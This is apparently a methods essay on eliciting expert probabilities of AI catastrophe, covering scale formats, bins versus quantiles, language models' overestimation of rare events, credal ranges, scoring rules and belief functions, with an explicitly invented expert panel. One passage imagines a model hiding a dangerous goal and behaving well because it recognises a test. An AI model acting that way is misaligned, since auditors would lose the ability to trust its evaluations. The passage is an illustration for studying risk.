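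Wording the scale differently can change answers even without examples. *Effects of a relative-frequency elicitation question on likelihood judgment accuracy* reports three experiments in which college students answered 40 general-knowledge questions and judged how likely they were to be right. Some gave a probability, while others said how many they would get right out of 100 questions about which they felt equally certain. The second group's judgements tended to be lower and less scattered, and they claimed complete certainty less often. This supports the idea that the scale was partly responsible for the result of the graduates' survey, though the students were judging their own knowledge, not rare events.

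Experts may not have a firm estimate for a better scale to uncover. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) cites a finding by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that people give too much weight to a tiny probability when a question draws attention to it and otherwise ignore it. A survey about extinction draws attention to such a probability by design, so respondents may give it too much weight.

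How much this matters depends on how the answers will be used. In the podcast, Karger points out that expected damage is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do, so a tenfold difference in probability makes a tenfold difference in the result. For that calculation, the gap between 0.3% and 3% matters far more than the gap between 50% and 60%. But a government that only wants to keep the risk below 5% can treat 0.3% and 3% alike.

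### Fixed dates and fixed probabilities

An organiser can ask about timing by setting dates and asking for probabilities, or the reverse. The AI Impacts survey randomly assigned people to the two formats. Half gave the probability that a milestone would be reached within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half said how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

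The forecast for machines that outperform humans at every task was 34 years away with fixed dates and 17 years away with fixed probabilities. That 17-year gap is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. Fixed dates also produced later forecasts in 2016 and 2022. Anchoring could be the reason, since one format shows people a date 50 years off and the other shows them a probability of 90%, but the survey did not test this. Grace and colleagues combine the two formats in their main results so that neither alone determines the forecast, though the truth may not lie between them.

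When a question fixes the probabilities and asks for years, levels of 10%, 50% and 90% are too high for a catastrophe. An expert who gives the event a 5% chance in total could only answer "never" three times. Lower levels would work better, such as 0.1%, 1% and 10%, with "never" as an allowed answer. Asking for years can also be checked against asking for probabilities by fixed years. An expert who shares LEAP's medians for rapid AI progress (1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100) should name the same three years when asked when the probability will reach those levels. If a random half of the panel is asked for years and puts the 5% point at 2040, the change in format probably shifts the answer by about ten years.

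### Bins and quantiles

A similar choice arises with quantities, such as the number of people AI will kill by 2100. Organisers usually divide the possible values into bins and ask for the probability of each. They can also ask for quantiles, such as the number that the expert thinks the death toll has a 90% chance of staying below.

Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, compared the bin and quantile formats in a study with the Forecasting Research Institute. They recruited 1,147 people online for seven surveys, five of them on forecasting. One question was about the price of a US dollar in Russian roubles on 31 May 2024. In the bin format, people divided 100% among five ranges, from "less than 80" to "95 or more". In the quantile format, they gave the value that the price had a 5% chance of not exceeding, then did the same for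 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%. Everyone answered the same two sets of questions in the first and last surveys, with the formats swapped in the last.

Quantiles were much better than bins for identifying good forecasters. The correlation between a person's accuracy in the first and last surveys was 0.58 for quantiles and 0.26 for bins. Accuracy in the three intervening surveys explained 66% of the variation in accuracy on the first and last surveys for quantiles, and 17% for bins. An organiser who plans to give more weight to better forecasters should therefore prefer quantiles for the test questions.

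This doesn't show that quantile answers are closer to the truth, because Zhu and colleagues scored the two formats by different formulas. Their simulations suggest that the formula for bins separates good forecasters from bad ones poorly when the outcome is unsurprising. Some respondents also misunderstood the quantile question and entered numbers that fell where they should have risen. Bins, however, can reduce overprecision, the habit of giving ranges that are too narrow. In a doctoral dissertation, Haran found that bins covering every possible value reduced it and sometimes eliminated it. In *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, Goldstein and Rothschild (2014) controlled what information people saw, so that each question had a right answer. They found that laypeople could be highly accurate, but that their accuracy depended strongly on how they were asked.

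None of these experiments concerned rare catastrophes, which the usual quantiles would miss. An expert who gives a 1% chance to AI killing 800 million people can consistently report a 95% quantile of a few thousand deaths, and that answer wouldn't reveal the larger risk. The organiser has to ask about the tail directly: "What number of deaths do you think has only a 1% chance of being exceeded? And a 0.1% chance?" Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend asking for thresholds like these because experts then choose the cut-off points instead of using the organiser's bins.

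### Language models and rare events

Language models now come close to the best human forecasters on ordinary questions and cost little to use, so an organiser may want to add a few to the panel. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) tested how 24 models handle rare events. They ran 15 cities in Micropolis, an open-source version of the game SimCity, paused each city at two points and gave the models a written report on its history. From each pause, they ran the game forward 1,000 times with different random numbers. If a disaster happened in 15 of the 1,000 runs, its true probability was about 1.5%.

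On 940 questions about events with a true probability of 5% or less, the true probability averaged 1.5%. The models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%, roughly three to twenty times too high. More capable models overestimated less, but none scored better than answering 5% to every question would.

Some of the overshoot comes from how the questions were selected. Suppose a forecaster can't tell a 1% event from a 9% event and says 5% for both. The forecaster is right on average, but a test that keeps only the rarer event will show a fivefold overestimate. The models also had only a partial report on each city, and most had little time to reason. Answering 5% to everything has an unfair advantage too, since it relies on knowing how Lee and colleagues picked the questions.

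But in FreeCiv, a strategy game, the same models' answers bunched together whatever the true probability was, so their errors don't look like simple pessimism. On average, they gave 26% to events with a true probability of about 9%, and only 38% to events with one of about 91%.

In a smaller test, eight models overestimated the probability of rare events by an average of 15 percentage points when each prompt contained one question and 7 points when it contained 50. The prompt gave 0.65 and 0.03 as examples of the answer format, and one model, GPT-5 Mini, answered exactly 0.65 to almost a quarter of the questions it received one at a time. Excluding all answers of 0.65 reduced the difference between single-question and 50-question prompts but did not remove it.

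A language model's estimate of 5% for an AI catastrophe is therefore weak evidence that the probability is anywhere near 5%. Dividing the estimate by a fixed number, such as three or twenty, wouldn't correct it, because the size of the error changes with the model, the prompt and the choice of questions. An organiser who still wants to include models should first ask them, in the same format, about rare events whose probability can be checked.

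The simulated worlds may be more useful for testing people. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock proposed in 2022 that forecasters should practise on probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds before they forecast existential risks. An organiser could also give the same simulated events to two groups in different formats, to see how much their answers differ and which format is more accurate. A thousand runs can only measure probabilities down to about 0.1%. An organiser would need about 30 million runs, or roughly 38 days on a single processor core, to expect to see an event with a chance of 1 in 30 million once.

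### Measuring the effect of the format

No scale is neutral. On an ordinary slider from 0 to 100%, everything below 1% shares a hundredth of the length. On a logarithmic scale each equal step multiplies the probability by ten, so there is as much room between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. But a logarithmic scale that runs down to 1 in 10 million gives most of its length to tiny numbers, and could pull answers down. The safest course is to use both formats and publish the difference:

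1. Divide the respondents into two groups at random. One group types a percentage, with decimals allowed. The other marks a logarithmic scale that shows each value both as a percentage and as "1 in X". Extend the scale above 50% too, with marks at 90% and 99%, because some experts will need them.
2. Put reference events on both sides of the likely answer. Runs of coin tosses are convenient because their probabilities are exact: at least one head in three tosses (88%), three heads in a row (12.5%), seven in a row (0.8%), ten in a row (0.1%) and twenty in a row (about 1 in a million).
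3. Offer "impossible" and "don't know" as separate answers.
4. Ask both groups about a few events whose probability the organiser knows and the list doesn't show. Include at least one near 1%, such as dying in a car accident at some time in one's life.
5. Divide the higher median by the lower one and publish the result as the format error, together with both medians.

The result might look like this for an invented survey of 400 AI researchers:

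| Format | Respondents | Median for an AI catastrophe by 2100 | Median for death from a bee or wasp sting (true figure: about 1 in 50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 200 | 5% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Logarithmic scale with reference events | 200 | 1% | 1 in 20,000 |

The format error is a factor of 5, so the headline should be "1% or 5%, depending on how we asked". A fivefold error would be almost as large as the eightfold gap between the tournament's AI experts and its superforecasters. The organiser should also check how often chance alone would produce a ratio this large, by shuffling the respondents between the two groups many times and recalculating the ratio. On the sting question, the median is 2.5 times too high with the logarithmic scale, instead of 50 times. That is a reason to trust the logarithmic scale more for very rare events, but it is weak evidence about answers between 1%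 and 5%, so the organiser also needs a test event in that range.

Five experts are too few to divide into groups, so each member of the invented panel would have to answer in both formats, preferably some days apart. Suppose B, C, D and E give the same answers in both, while A says 0.1% in percentages and 1 in 20,000 on the logarithmic scale. Using A's logarithmic answer raises the ratio of the highest answer to the lowest from 400 to 8,000, but the median stays at 5% and the mean at 11.2%. The organiser shows A both numbers and asks which one A would defend. A keeps 0.1% and explains that "1 in 20,000" only meant "very small".

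## Ask for a range of probabilities

Expert A in the invented panel settled on 0.1%, but might have accepted 0.05% or 0.5% just as readily. If the organiser accepts ranges, A can say so. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 published estimates of existential dangers and judged each method partly by whether it lets people state their confidence. One researcher they quote, writing about extreme solar storms, concluded only that the probability was "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely". An expert who gives a numerical range can be just as open about their uncertainty while still committing to limits.

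### Buying and selling prices

The two ends of a credal interval are the lower and upper probability, which the statistician Peter Walley interpreted as betting prices. For a ticket that pays £1 if an event happens, the lower probability is the highest price at which the expert would buy it, and the upper probability is the lowest price at which the expert would sell it. Someone with a range of 1% to 20% would buy for up to 1p, sell for 20p or more, and do neither in between. Someone with a single probability of 5% would buy below 5p and sell above it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* explains that earlier theory assumed anyone unwilling to buy a bet at some price must be happy to sell it at that price, an assumption Walley's theory drops.

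*A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* (Miranda) gives the example of a game-show contestant who draws a ball from an urn. A green ball is worth €10,000, a red one €5,000 and a black one nothing. The contestant knows there are no black balls, but not how many are red. A cautious contestant would pay up to €5,000 to play, since all the balls could be red. Before looking at the ball, the same contestant wouldn't sell the prize for less than €10,000, since all the balls could be green.

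Bets work badly for an AI catastrophe, because £1 might buy nothing after a tenth of humanity has died, and nobody could collect it after extinction. An organiser can instead find an expert's lower and upper probabilities by asking them to compare the catastrophe with runs of heads in coin tosses. For each run, the expert says whether the catastrophe is more likely, less likely, or they can't tell. Suppose an expert finds it less likely than two heads in a row (25%) and more likely than five (3.1%), but can't tell for three (12.5%) or four (6.3%). The lower probability is then between 3.1% and 6.3%, and the upper between 12.5% and 25%. Comparing the catastrophe with draws from an imaginary urn of 1,000 balls allows finer distinctions.

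It is also worth asking for the probability that the catastrophe does *not* happen. An expert who answers 1% to 20% for the catastrophe should answer 80% to 99% for its absence. Lower probabilities of 20% for the catastrophe and 90% for its absence would be a mistake, because the expert would pay 20p for a ticket worth £1 if the catastrophe happens and 90p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't, spending £1.10 to get back £1.

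Separate ranges can lose information about how outcomes are linked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes an urn of 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. The probability of red is 1/3, while blue and yellow each range from 0 to 2/3. Those ranges alone would allow both blue and yellow to have a probability of 0, although the two must add up to 2/3. A credal set avoids this because it contains only complete, consistent distributions, which the encyclopedia compares to a committee whose members each hold one full set of probabilities. The same problem arises if an expert gives one range for extinction and another for permanent loss of control, so the organiser should ask whether a high value for one goes with a high or low value for the other.

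Some ranges come from calculation. Suppose a catastrophe needs two conditions, and an expert gives them probabilities of 60% and 50% but doesn't know how the conditions are related. The chance of both is anywhere from 10% to 50%. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 30%, which assumes that the conditions are independent.

### What "1% to 20%" can mean

An expert who writes "1% to 20%" may be declining to choose a single number, because every number in the range seems defensible and none seems better than the rest. Asked about the die with three hidden faces, this expert would answer "1/6 to 4/6" without giving a single probability.

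Another expert may have in mind a spread of possible values, some more likely than others. For example, an observer who gives each hidden face an even chance of carrying a star thinks the chance of rolling a star is 1/6 with probability 1/8, 2/6 with probability 3/8, 3/6 with probability 3/8 and 4/6 with probability 1/8. The weighted average is 5/12, so this observer has a single probability of rolling a star, and the range shows the possible values and weights used to calculate it.

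The expert may also be predicting a change of mind: "I'm at 5% today, but next year I could be anywhere between 1% and 20%." This depends on what the expert expects to learn. If someone is about to turn the die over, the observer expects to move from 5/12 to 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 or 4/6, but an equally ignorant observer expects no change if nobody will ever look. The possible future estimates, weighted by their chances, must also average to the current one. An expert at 5% who expects to end up at either 1% or 20% can therefore give the higher figure only about a 21% chance. If it were more likely than that, the expert should already be above 5%.

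The organiser can separate these meanings with follow-up questions:

| What the expert means | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Declining to choose | "Do you have any reason to prefer one number in your range to another?" |
| A spread of possible values | "Which unknown fact does the probability depend on? What would your probability be in each case, and how likely is each case?" |
| An expected change of mind | "What is your probability today? Give a range that has an 80% chance of containing your answer a year from now." |

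An organiser can check the last of these ranges by asking again in a year.

Some experts may have a single probability but be unable to find it. Miranda calls this incompleteness, as opposed to indeterminacy, where there is no single probability to find. More time or finer comparisons should narrow an incomplete answer. People's bets on the urn of marbles suggest that indeterminacy is real too. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on blue, but prefer "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow". The first choice makes sense only if red is more likely than blue, and the second only if red is less likely, so no hidden probability explains both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some experiments found this pattern less often than researchers usually assume. It also gives another explanation for the pattern, that people suspect whoever offers the bet of having an advantage.

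### The four-step question

For quantities, researchers have a tested way to ask for a range. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, describe a procedure in which experts answer privately, discuss their answers and then answer again. The experts answer four questions about each quantity:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
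2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

An expert might estimate that AI systems will cause between 20 and 500 deaths next year, with a best guess of 80 and 70% confidence in the range. Hemming and colleagues ask for the lowest and highest plausible values before the best guess, so that experts consider the evidence for each extreme and don't anchor on their best guess. The word "plausible" is meant to discourage useless limits. They set the minimum confidence at 50% because anyone less confident than that thinks the truth is more likely to lie outside the range. In their experience, experts rarely believe this.

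If an expert is 70% confident in each of ten ranges, about seven should contain the truth. Checks like this usually show that ranges are too narrow. People's 90% ranges typically contain the truth only about half the time. Experts can be as overconfident as novices because their ranges, though centred closer to the truth, are also narrower.

The four-step question seems to help. Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues tested it on 79 epidemiologists, public health experts, ecologists and biologists in three small studies, reported in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (2010). Ranges that should have contained the truth 80% of the time did so 68.1% of the time, which was much better than in earlier research. In the two studies that also tested a three-question version, the four-step question reduced overconfidence by 0.61 standard deviations more, but the confidence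 interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true advantage could be negligible or very large.

A contributor to the online discussion *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025) doubts that any mathematical correction would work consistently, because the problem is psychological. Such corrections include stretching every range by a fixed amount. The contributor thinks that some psychological techniques might help a lot. Asking for less certainty may be one of them. In one comparison, 90% ranges were too narrow, 70% ranges were about right and 50% ranges were too wide.

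### Why a one-off event is different

In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, 76 participants used the four steps to estimate 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef, and researchers could compare the ranges with what happened. An AI catastrophe, however, will either happen or not, so its outcome expressed as a probability will be 1 or 0, and neither lies between 1% and 20%. An expert therefore can't sensibly say how confident they are that the range "contains the truth".

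For single events, Hemming and colleagues drop the confidence question and ask only for the lowest probability, the highest probability and the best guess. Experts then don't have to state a probability about their own probability. But without a stated confidence level, it is unclear how extreme the "lowest" value should be, so two experts with the same opinion can give ranges of different widths.

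Repeated events don't have this problem, even when the question is about a probability. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) follows the IDEA protocol to estimate the damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks. Experts give a most likely value and a confidence interval for each part of the model, such as the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year and the chance that a tactic succeeds. A computer then combines random draws from those ranges to get a distribution of the total damage. Attackers try the same tactics many times, so each tactic has a true success rate that someone could measure, but there is no such rate for a catastrophe that can happen only once.

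Ranges can still be tested over many different events. If an expert gives 5% to 20% to each of 100 unrelated events, roughly 5 to 20 of them should happen. That doesn't test any single range, and an expert who always answers "0 to 100%" would pass. Another option is to ask about a quantity instead. Karger and colleagues propose that separate teams of forecasters predict each other's median answers, which the organisers can score almost at once. An expert could use the four steps to give a range for the other team's median, and the organiser could then check whether the median fell inside it. However, this would test what the expert knows about other forecasters, and only indirectly what they know about AI.

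### Rewarding an honest range

Organisers can score single probabilities with a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. A forecaster who thinks there is a 60% chance of rain expects the smallest penalty from saying 60%.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane prove in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (2011) that no continuous score expressed as a single number can be strictly proper for ranges. Under a strictly proper score, a forecaster always does best only by reporting their true range. In their examples, if the organiser measures the penalty from whichever end of the range is closer to the outcome, everyone can escape it by answering "0 to 100%". If the organiser then adds the width of the range to the penalty, an answer of 25% to 75% gets a penalty of 0.5625 whatever happens, while a plain 50% gets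 0.25. A forecaster whose honest answer is 25% to 75% would therefore do better to hide their uncertainty. Walley's prices don't solve the problem, because a person can pretend to have a wider range than they do and wait for better terms.

In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use this kind of result to argue that it is inconsistent to hold both that beliefs are rational because they are close to the truth and that rational beliefs can be ranges. For a survey organiser, the more practical question is whether some weaker incentive would be enough.

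Seidenfeld and colleagues offer a method that uses two separate scores. The first is the Brier penalty plus 1 if the event does *not* happen. A cautious forecaster, who judges every answer by its worst expected result, does best on this score by reporting the lowest probability in their range. The second score adds the 1 if the event does happen, so the same forecaster does best by reporting the highest. But one score must take absolute priority over the other. If the organiser adds them together, an honest answer of "0 to 100%" receives a total penalty of 2 whether or not the event happens, while a plain 50% receives only 1.5. Absolute priority is hard to arrange with money, since a large enough payment on one score will make up for a loss on the other.

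*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) proposes a method in which the decision-maker who will use the forecast announces a lottery over ways of turning a range into one number, such as taking the midpoint or a point 30% of the way up. After the expert reports a range, the decision-maker draws one of these ways, acts on the resulting number and pays the expert a share of the benefit. If the expert settles their own indecision in the same way, their best strategy is to report their true range, because moving either end would make some of the possible decisions worse. The method also needs a decision in which every probability leads to a different best action. *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (2026) describes the closest recent work on scoring credal sets as mainly theoretical, without a fully operational protocol.

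These difficulties are a weaker argument for point estimates than they seem, because point estimates are also hard to score. Ordinary proper scores assume that the forecaster cares only about the expected payment. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) proves that any score that stays proper at every degree of risk aversion must either ignore the forecaster's answer or reveal only whether it is above or below 50%. All five members of the invented panel are below 50%, so such a score would treat them alike. In any case, nobody can pay experts for a correct forecast of extinction. An organiser can score best guesses on questions that resolve soon, and use the ranges, which earn no payment, to judge how firm those guesses are.

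### Evidence that widens a range

Learning something can make a range wider, an effect called dilation. The philosopher Roger White illustrates it with a fair coin and a claim about which you know nothing. Someone writes the claim on one side of the coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side, and paints over the coin so that you can't tell which side is heads. Before the toss, your probability of heads is 50%. The coin lands with the claim face up, which means it landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false. Your probability of heads is now the same as your probability for the claim, anything from 0 to 100%. The range would have been just as wide if the denial had landed face up.

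White considers this absurd, since you knew before the toss that your range would widen whatever happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two replies. First, the result is relevant, because it ties heads to a claim you can't judge. People with different firm opinions about the claim would also come to disagree about heads, without any of them reasoning badly. Second, the two outcomes leave you with different credal sets, even though the range for heads is the same. In one case the coin landed heads if the claim is true, and in the other if it is false.

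Tests of AI systems could easily have this effect. Imagine an auditor who thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is hiding a dangerous goal. A harmless model has a 50% chance of behaving unusually well in a certain test. A dangerous model might behave well because it recognises the test, or badly because it doesn't, and the auditor will say only that its chance of behaving well is between 10% and 90%. The auditor's 10% then becomes a range from about 2% to 17%, whether the model behaves well or badly. Without knowing whether dangerous models recognise the test, the auditor can't tell whether the result makes a hidden goal more or less likely.

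The width of a range is a poor measure of how much evidence an expert has, because two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other can also leave the expert with a wide range. If a briefing widens the panel's ranges, the organiser should ask what determines how the new evidence is interpreted.

Ranges can also be slow to narrow. Someone who starts at "0 to 100%" will stay there after almost any evidence, which is a good reason to discourage that answer. Less extreme ranges have a milder form of the problem. If an expert starts at 1% to 20% and sees evidence that is five times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, the range moves to about 5% to 56%. The evidence multiplies the odds at both ends by five, so the ratio between them stays the same. One proposed remedy is to discard the distributions that made the evidence look very unlikely, but nobody has fully worked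 out how to do this.

### A single number and its resilience

Instead of a range, an expert can show how much evidence lies behind a single probability by also stating its resilience, meaning how little it would change in response to new evidence. Suppose you start by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. Seeing the first toss land heads moves your probability of heads on the next toss from 50% to 67%. If you had already seen 50 heads in 100 tosses, one more head would move it only from 50% to 50.5%.

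An organiser could ask for this directly: "What would your probability be if the next generation of AI models showed clear signs of deceiving their developers? And if careful tests found none?" The answers would help to distinguish Lohn's two imaginary experts, who both gave 25% although one had hardly any evidence. A range, unlike a single number, may not let a decision-maker rank every option, and the philosopher Adam Elga objects to ranges for this reason.

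But a probability can be resilient without reflecting much knowledge. The expert may be stubborn, or may know very little and expect to learn nothing before it is too late. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that resilience can't justify preferring a bet on a coin known to be fair to a bet on an unknown coin, unless decision theory changes as well. Experts' answers about resilience are still useful alongside a range, because they show which findings would change their minds.

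### The panel's ranges

The organiser of the invented panel now asks for a lowest probability, a highest and a best guess. The best guesses are the same as before:

| Expert | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 0.01% to 1% |
| B | 1% | 0.1% to 5% |
| C | 5% | 1% to 15% |
| D | 10% | 5% to 20% |
| E | 40% | 10% to 70% |

The five experts make ten pairs. In seven of them the ranges overlap, even for C and E, whose best guesses are 5% and 40%. Two of these overlaps are as small as they can be: A and C share only the value 1%, and B and D only the value 5%. Three pairs remain apart:

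| Pair | Ratio of best guesses | Ratio of the nearest ends of their ranges |
|---|---|---|
| A and E | 400 | 10 |
| A and D | 100 | 5 |
| B and E | 40 | 2 |

A and E still disagree, because A won't go above 1% and E won't go below 10%. Slightly wider ranges would close the gap between B and E, and people tend to make their ranges too narrow. No probability is acceptable to more than three of the five.

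Overlapping ranges don't prove that two experts agree. C and E could both accept 12% and still have opposite views of how AI will develop. The overlap also depends on what each expert meant. If C was declining to choose, C's and E's ranges overlap from 10% to 15%. But if C was predicting a change of mind, C's probability today is 5%. That is outside both A's and E's ranges, so the number of pairs that don't overlap rises from three to five.

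## Ask for the evidence for and against

Expert A in the invented panel won't accept a probability of catastrophe above 1%, but the range doesn't show why. A may have strong evidence that a catastrophe won't happen, or may have hardly any evidence and expect things to turn out well. A belief function distinguishes these cases because the expert records ignorance as a separate number.

### A witness who may be wrong

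Shafer, in *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, explains the idea with a witness, Betty, who says that a tree has fallen on his car. In Shafer's experience, witnesses like her are reliable 90% of the time, so her report justifies a 90% degree of belief that the tree fell on the car. The other 10% counts neither for nor against her claim, because an unreliable witness can still happen to be right.

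Probability theory doesn't allow the 10% to be left unassigned. To get a probability that the tree fell, Shafer would have to estimate how often unreliable witnesses are right about such things, and he might have nothing to base the estimate on. His 1976 book, which built on work by the statistician Arthur Dempster, set out a theory that doesn't need this estimate, now known as Dempster–Shafer theory.

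For an AI catastrophe, the expert divides a total of 1, called mass, into three parts: C for evidence that a catastrophe will happen, N for evidence that it won't, and I for ignorance. Two figures follow:

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I = 1 − N

Betty's report has the masses [0.9, 0, 0.1], which give a Belief of 0.9 and a Plausibility of 1. The die with three hidden faces has the masses [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], which give a star a Belief of 1/6 and a Plausibility of 4/6.

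If there are more than two outcomes, an expert can also assign mass to a group of them. For example, an expert might assign 0.1 to AI causing either extinction or a permanent loss of control, based on evidence that doesn't show which. Belief in any group is the total mass on that group and on smaller groups inside it. Plausibility is the total mass on everything that overlaps with it.

Belief and Plausibility look like the lower and upper probabilities of the last section, and some researchers use them that way. Shafer rejects this, because Betty's 90% describes how often witnesses like her are reliable, not a limit on how often trees fall on cars. Smets (2000) lists five interpretations of belief functions that are all called "Dempster–Shafer theory", and blames the shared name for most of the confusion in the literature. Philosophers are still debating too, and Smith (2022), in *Respecting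 evidence*, argues that belief functions, rather than sets of probabilities, are the better model of how beliefs should follow evidence.

### Two extra questions

In a May 2026 brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking experts for a probability but add two questions: "How strong is the evidence supporting this hypothetical outcome?" and "How strong is the evidence against this hypothetical outcome?" Subtracting both answers from 1 gives the expert's ignorance.

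Lohn also offers a version that asks how certain the expert is that the risk will occur and how certain that it won't, but rightly prefers the wording about evidence. An expert who is used to probabilities may answer "10% certain that it will, 90% certain that it won't". Those figures add up to 100%, so nothing is left to represent ignorance, and the organiser gets a point estimate again.

But the strength of evidence has no obvious unit. In *Weighing Evidence*, Shafer and Tversky treat probabilities and belief functions as two languages for judging evidence, and compare what the numbers on each scale mean. An organiser could explain the belief-function scale by comparing the expert's evidence to a witness's word: "Suppose your only evidence were one person's word that a catastrophe is coming. How reliable would that person have to be to support that claim as strongly as your actual evidence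 does?"

Separate questions also allow impossible answers. An expert who is impressed by both sides might give 0.6 for and 0.7 against, which add up to more than 1. A form with three boxes (for, against and ignorance) that must total 1 prevents this. The form should explain that ignorance means missing or unreliable evidence, not randomness. Someone who knows that a coin is fair would assign masses of 0.5 for heads, 0.5 against and 0 to ignorance.

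An organiser can't work out these masses from an old survey. Lohn shows that an answer of 20% could mean [0.2, 0, 0.8], from an expert who has some evidence for a catastrophe and none against, or [0.2, 0.8, 0], from one who thinks the evidence is complete. An analyst could also decide that the second expert is only 30% reliable and apply discounting, which multiplies C and N by 0.3 and moves the rest to ignorance, giving [0.06, 0.24, 0.7].

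### From three numbers to a probability

Anyone who wants to calculate expected damage still needs a single probability. Most ways of getting one from the three masses amount to deciding how much of the ignorance to count towards a catastrophe:

probability = C + (share of ignorance × I)

Lohn's formula, C ÷ (C + N), divides the ignorance in the same ratio as the evidence, which gave 1/3 for the die. Smets's rule, C + I/2, splits it evenly, which gave 5/12. Smets called this result the pignistic probability, from the Latin word for a bet, and meant it only for making decisions.

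Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, describes another method, which starts from the probability someone held before seeing the evidence and multiplies its odds by (C + I) ÷ (N + I). The table applies all three to Lohn's masses for the sceptical and concerned groups, whose answers were 250-fold apart:

| Method | Sceptics [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | Concerned [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | Ratio |
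|---|---|---|---|
| Lohn: C ÷ (C + N) | 0.1% | 25% | 250 |
| Smets: C + I/2 | 25% | 50% | 2 |
| Pearl, starting from 50% | 33% | 50% | 1.5 |
| Pearl, starting from 1% | 0.5% | 1% | 2 |

The 250-fold gap appears only with Lohn's formula. A footnote in the brief describes ignorance as effectively a starting probability of 50%, but this fits the formula badly because C ÷ (C + N) leaves out ignorance.

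Under Smets's rule the two groups could still have the same Belief in a catastrophe, but only with different masses. Sceptics with [0.0005, 0.9985, 0.001] would answer 0.1%, and a concerned group with [0.0005, 0.5005, 0.499] would answer 25%. The sceptics are then almost certain that there will be no catastrophe, whereas in Lohn's version half of their mass is assigned to ignorance.

Under both rules, the two groups can have equal Belief only if the concerned group thinks it has almost no evidence. Adding a share of the ignorance can't lower the probability below C, so sceptics who answer 0.1% have a Belief of at most 0.1%. If the concerned group had the same Belief, nearly all of its 25% would come from ignorance. An analyst would get Lohn's masses for that group by treating a plain forecast of 25% as 0.2% reliable. People who have argued for years that AI is dangerous probably don't rate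 their own evidence that low, so equal Belief is an unlikely explanation for this gap.

The choice of rule also determines how the probability changes when an organiser discounts an expert they distrust. Under Lohn's formula, discounting [0.2, 0.8, 0] to [0.06, 0.24, 0.7] leaves the probability at 20%. Under Smets's rule, it rises from 20% to 41%, and it gets closer to 50% the less the organiser trusts the expert. A reader could mistake this rise for new evidence of danger.

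When an expert is completely ignorant, Lohn's formula divides zero by zero and gives no answer. Smets's rule gives a 50% probability of catastrophe, but only if the organiser lists two outcomes. If the organiser lists three (extinction, permanent loss of control and neither), the rule gives each a third, and the probability of catastrophe rises to 67%.

The organiser can avoid choosing a rule by asking for the expert's own probability as well. Suppose an expert gives the masses [0.05, 0.25, 0.7] and a probability of 10%. Lohn's formula would give 17% and Smets's 40%. The expert has in effect counted 7% of the ignorance towards a catastrophe, since 0.05 + 0.07 × 0.7 is about 0.10. The organiser can then ask why the expert counted 7% of it, which is a much narrower question than why they gave a probability of 10%.

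### Combining two experts

Lohn introduces the combination of evidence with two witnesses to a murder. Mrs Peacock, who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard. Miss Scarlett, who is 75% reliable, accuses Professor Plum. There was only one killer, so the witnesses can't both be reliable. If their reliability is independent, the masses multiply:

| Who is reliable | Calculation | Mass |
|---|---|---|
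| Both | 0.8 × 0.75 | 0.60 (impossible) |
| Only Mrs Peacock | 0.8 × 0.25 | 0.20 for Mustard |
| Only Miss Scarlett | 0.2 × 0.75 | 0.15 for Plum |
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.25 | 0.05 ignorance |

The 0.60 assigned to the impossible case is the conflict. Dempster's rule discards it and divides the rest by 1 − 0.60, which gives 0.50 for Mustard, 0.375 for Plum and 0.125 for ignorance. Yager's rule adds the conflict to the ignorance, which leaves 0.20 for Mustard, 0.15 for Plum and 0.65 for ignorance. Dempster's rule assumes that the evidence is consistent once the impossible case is removed, while Yager's counts the conflict as evidence that the jury knows less than it thought.

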